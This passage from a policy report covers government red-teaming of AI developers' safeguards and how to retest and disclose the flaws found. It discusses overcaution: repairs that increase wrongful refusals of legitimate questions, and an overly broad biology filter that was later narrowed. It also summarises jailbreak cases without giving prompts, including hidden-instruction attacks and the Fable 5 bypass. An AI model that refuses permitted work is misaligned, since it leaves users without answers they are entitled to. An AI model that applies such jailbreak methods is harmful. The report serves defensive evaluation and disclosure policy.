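UK AISI's work with OpenAI gives better evidence that repairs were checked. From May to August 2025 the institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. UK AISI supplied more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, others to better enforcement of the rules or more training for the filters. OpenAI says that by the end UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger, and that finding a broadly effective attack took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. The institute could see how the safeguards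 worked and OpenAI had switched off account bans, so some of the flaws would have been much harder for criminals to find.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repairs ranging from a patch to a redesign. Anthropic patched a weakness in its filters that left them vulnerable to hidden instructions. It redesigned its safeguards in response to a more general attack because it reasoned that a patch would have stopped only that version. In a third case, the government testers had recently used an automated system to turn a weak attack into an effective one, and Anthropic was still using the result to improve its defences.

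The two governments confirmed these repairs only in general terms. NIST said the companies had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of CAISI's work, and both NIST and UK AISI referred readers to the companies' posts. When Rozen and Godoy summarised American testing for Reuters in May 2026, they still had to attribute the findings and Anthropic's patches to the companies. The repairs probably happened as described, since both agencies could have objected, but neither published failure rates from before and after the repairs.

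A dispute in June 2026 involved the government more directly in repairs. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June. Three days later the US government restricted foreigners' access, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the official letter gave no specifics and that the company had received the evidence only verbally.

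The two sides also disagreed over whether this was a serious flaw. Fable 5 had identified software vulnerabilities and in one case written code to demonstrate one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, and calls the behaviour routine defensive work. That is a good argument that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, but a weaker one that the same method couldn't have unlocked something worse.

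Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and says that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The company also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which he reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The government's decision is firmer confirmation than in 2025, because it could have kept the model off the market. But it is still a decision to allow a product, and no test results have been published with it.

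Anthropic also proposed judging the severity of a jailbreak by four criteria: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many harmful tasks it enables, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could discover or obtain the method. The Amazon finding would have looked minor on the first criterion. Anthropic published a draft in July and invited criticism, which is sensible because developers who write the scale could underrate the flaws in their own systems.

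### Testing again with fresh cases

The 99% figure for Fable 5 covers only the technique in the report. An attacker who reads about the repair will try something slightly different, so a retest needs cases that the developer has not seen. Someone who knows the flaw but not the repair should write these cases. The assessor should also run them on the old version, and so should ask the operator to keep it available.

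Suppose that GDS repaired GOV.UK Chat's answer about giving a house to a sister, and an assessor got these invented results:

| Test | Old version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| The reported question, asked 50 times | 40 wrong | 0 wrong |
| 200 new questions about gifts of property | 24 wrong | 20 wrong |
| 200 tax questions that the guidance clearly answers | 8 refused | 30 refused |

The first row alone would suggest a complete success. The second suggests that GDS fixed one question and left most of the underlying problem, since four fewer errors could easily be luck. In the third row, 22 more people in every 200 get no answer to a legitimate question. The set of legitimate questions should include some that resemble the dangerous ones, because the repair is most likely to worsen the answers to those. For the house gift, the set might include transfers between spouses, where "no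 tax is due" is usually right.

Even a small increase in wrongful refusals affects many requests, because legitimate requests far outnumber attacks. If a service gets a million legitimate requests a day, a new filter that wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of them causes 5,000 more refusals a day. Anthropic says its new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, but gives no figure. Fable 5 users whose requests are flagged still get a notice and an answer from an older model.

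Developers can also fix safeguards that are too cautious. Fable 5 launched with a very broad filter on biology. Anthropic later consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the rules to describe in detail which harmless uses are allowed. After a change like this, testers have to try again to pass off dangerous requests as the newly permitted kind.

### What to publish and when

Many flaws can be published immediately with little risk. A false answer about capital gains tax gives criminals nothing to exploit, and more people will act on it each week it goes unreported. LITRG was therefore right to publish its finding without waiting for a repair.

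Secrecy is much easier to justify when a description would let someone repeat an attack. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure helps users but also gives bad actors a guide, and they treat the right timetable as an open question. Practice in ordinary software is only a partial guide, because software makers can usually fix a flaw completely before they publish it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so an assessor who waits for a complete repair before publishing may never publish. Collecting unrepaired flaws in one place creates another risk, so FLARE-AI stores no reports by default.

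An assessor can withhold the prompts and still publish the kind of harm, the success rate, the versions affected and the result of the retest. The usual mistake is to keep these findings secret along with the method. The findings in the unpublished CAMLIS report could have been released without the prompts, as could much of what the American centre has withheld since June 2026. Buyers could then compare products, and other developers would know to ask for the details privately.

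The assessor should set the publication date in the first private notice and postpone it only for a stated reason, such as a second company needing more time. If the flaw is still there on the publication date, the assessor should say so in the public report and tell users what to avoid until it is repaired.
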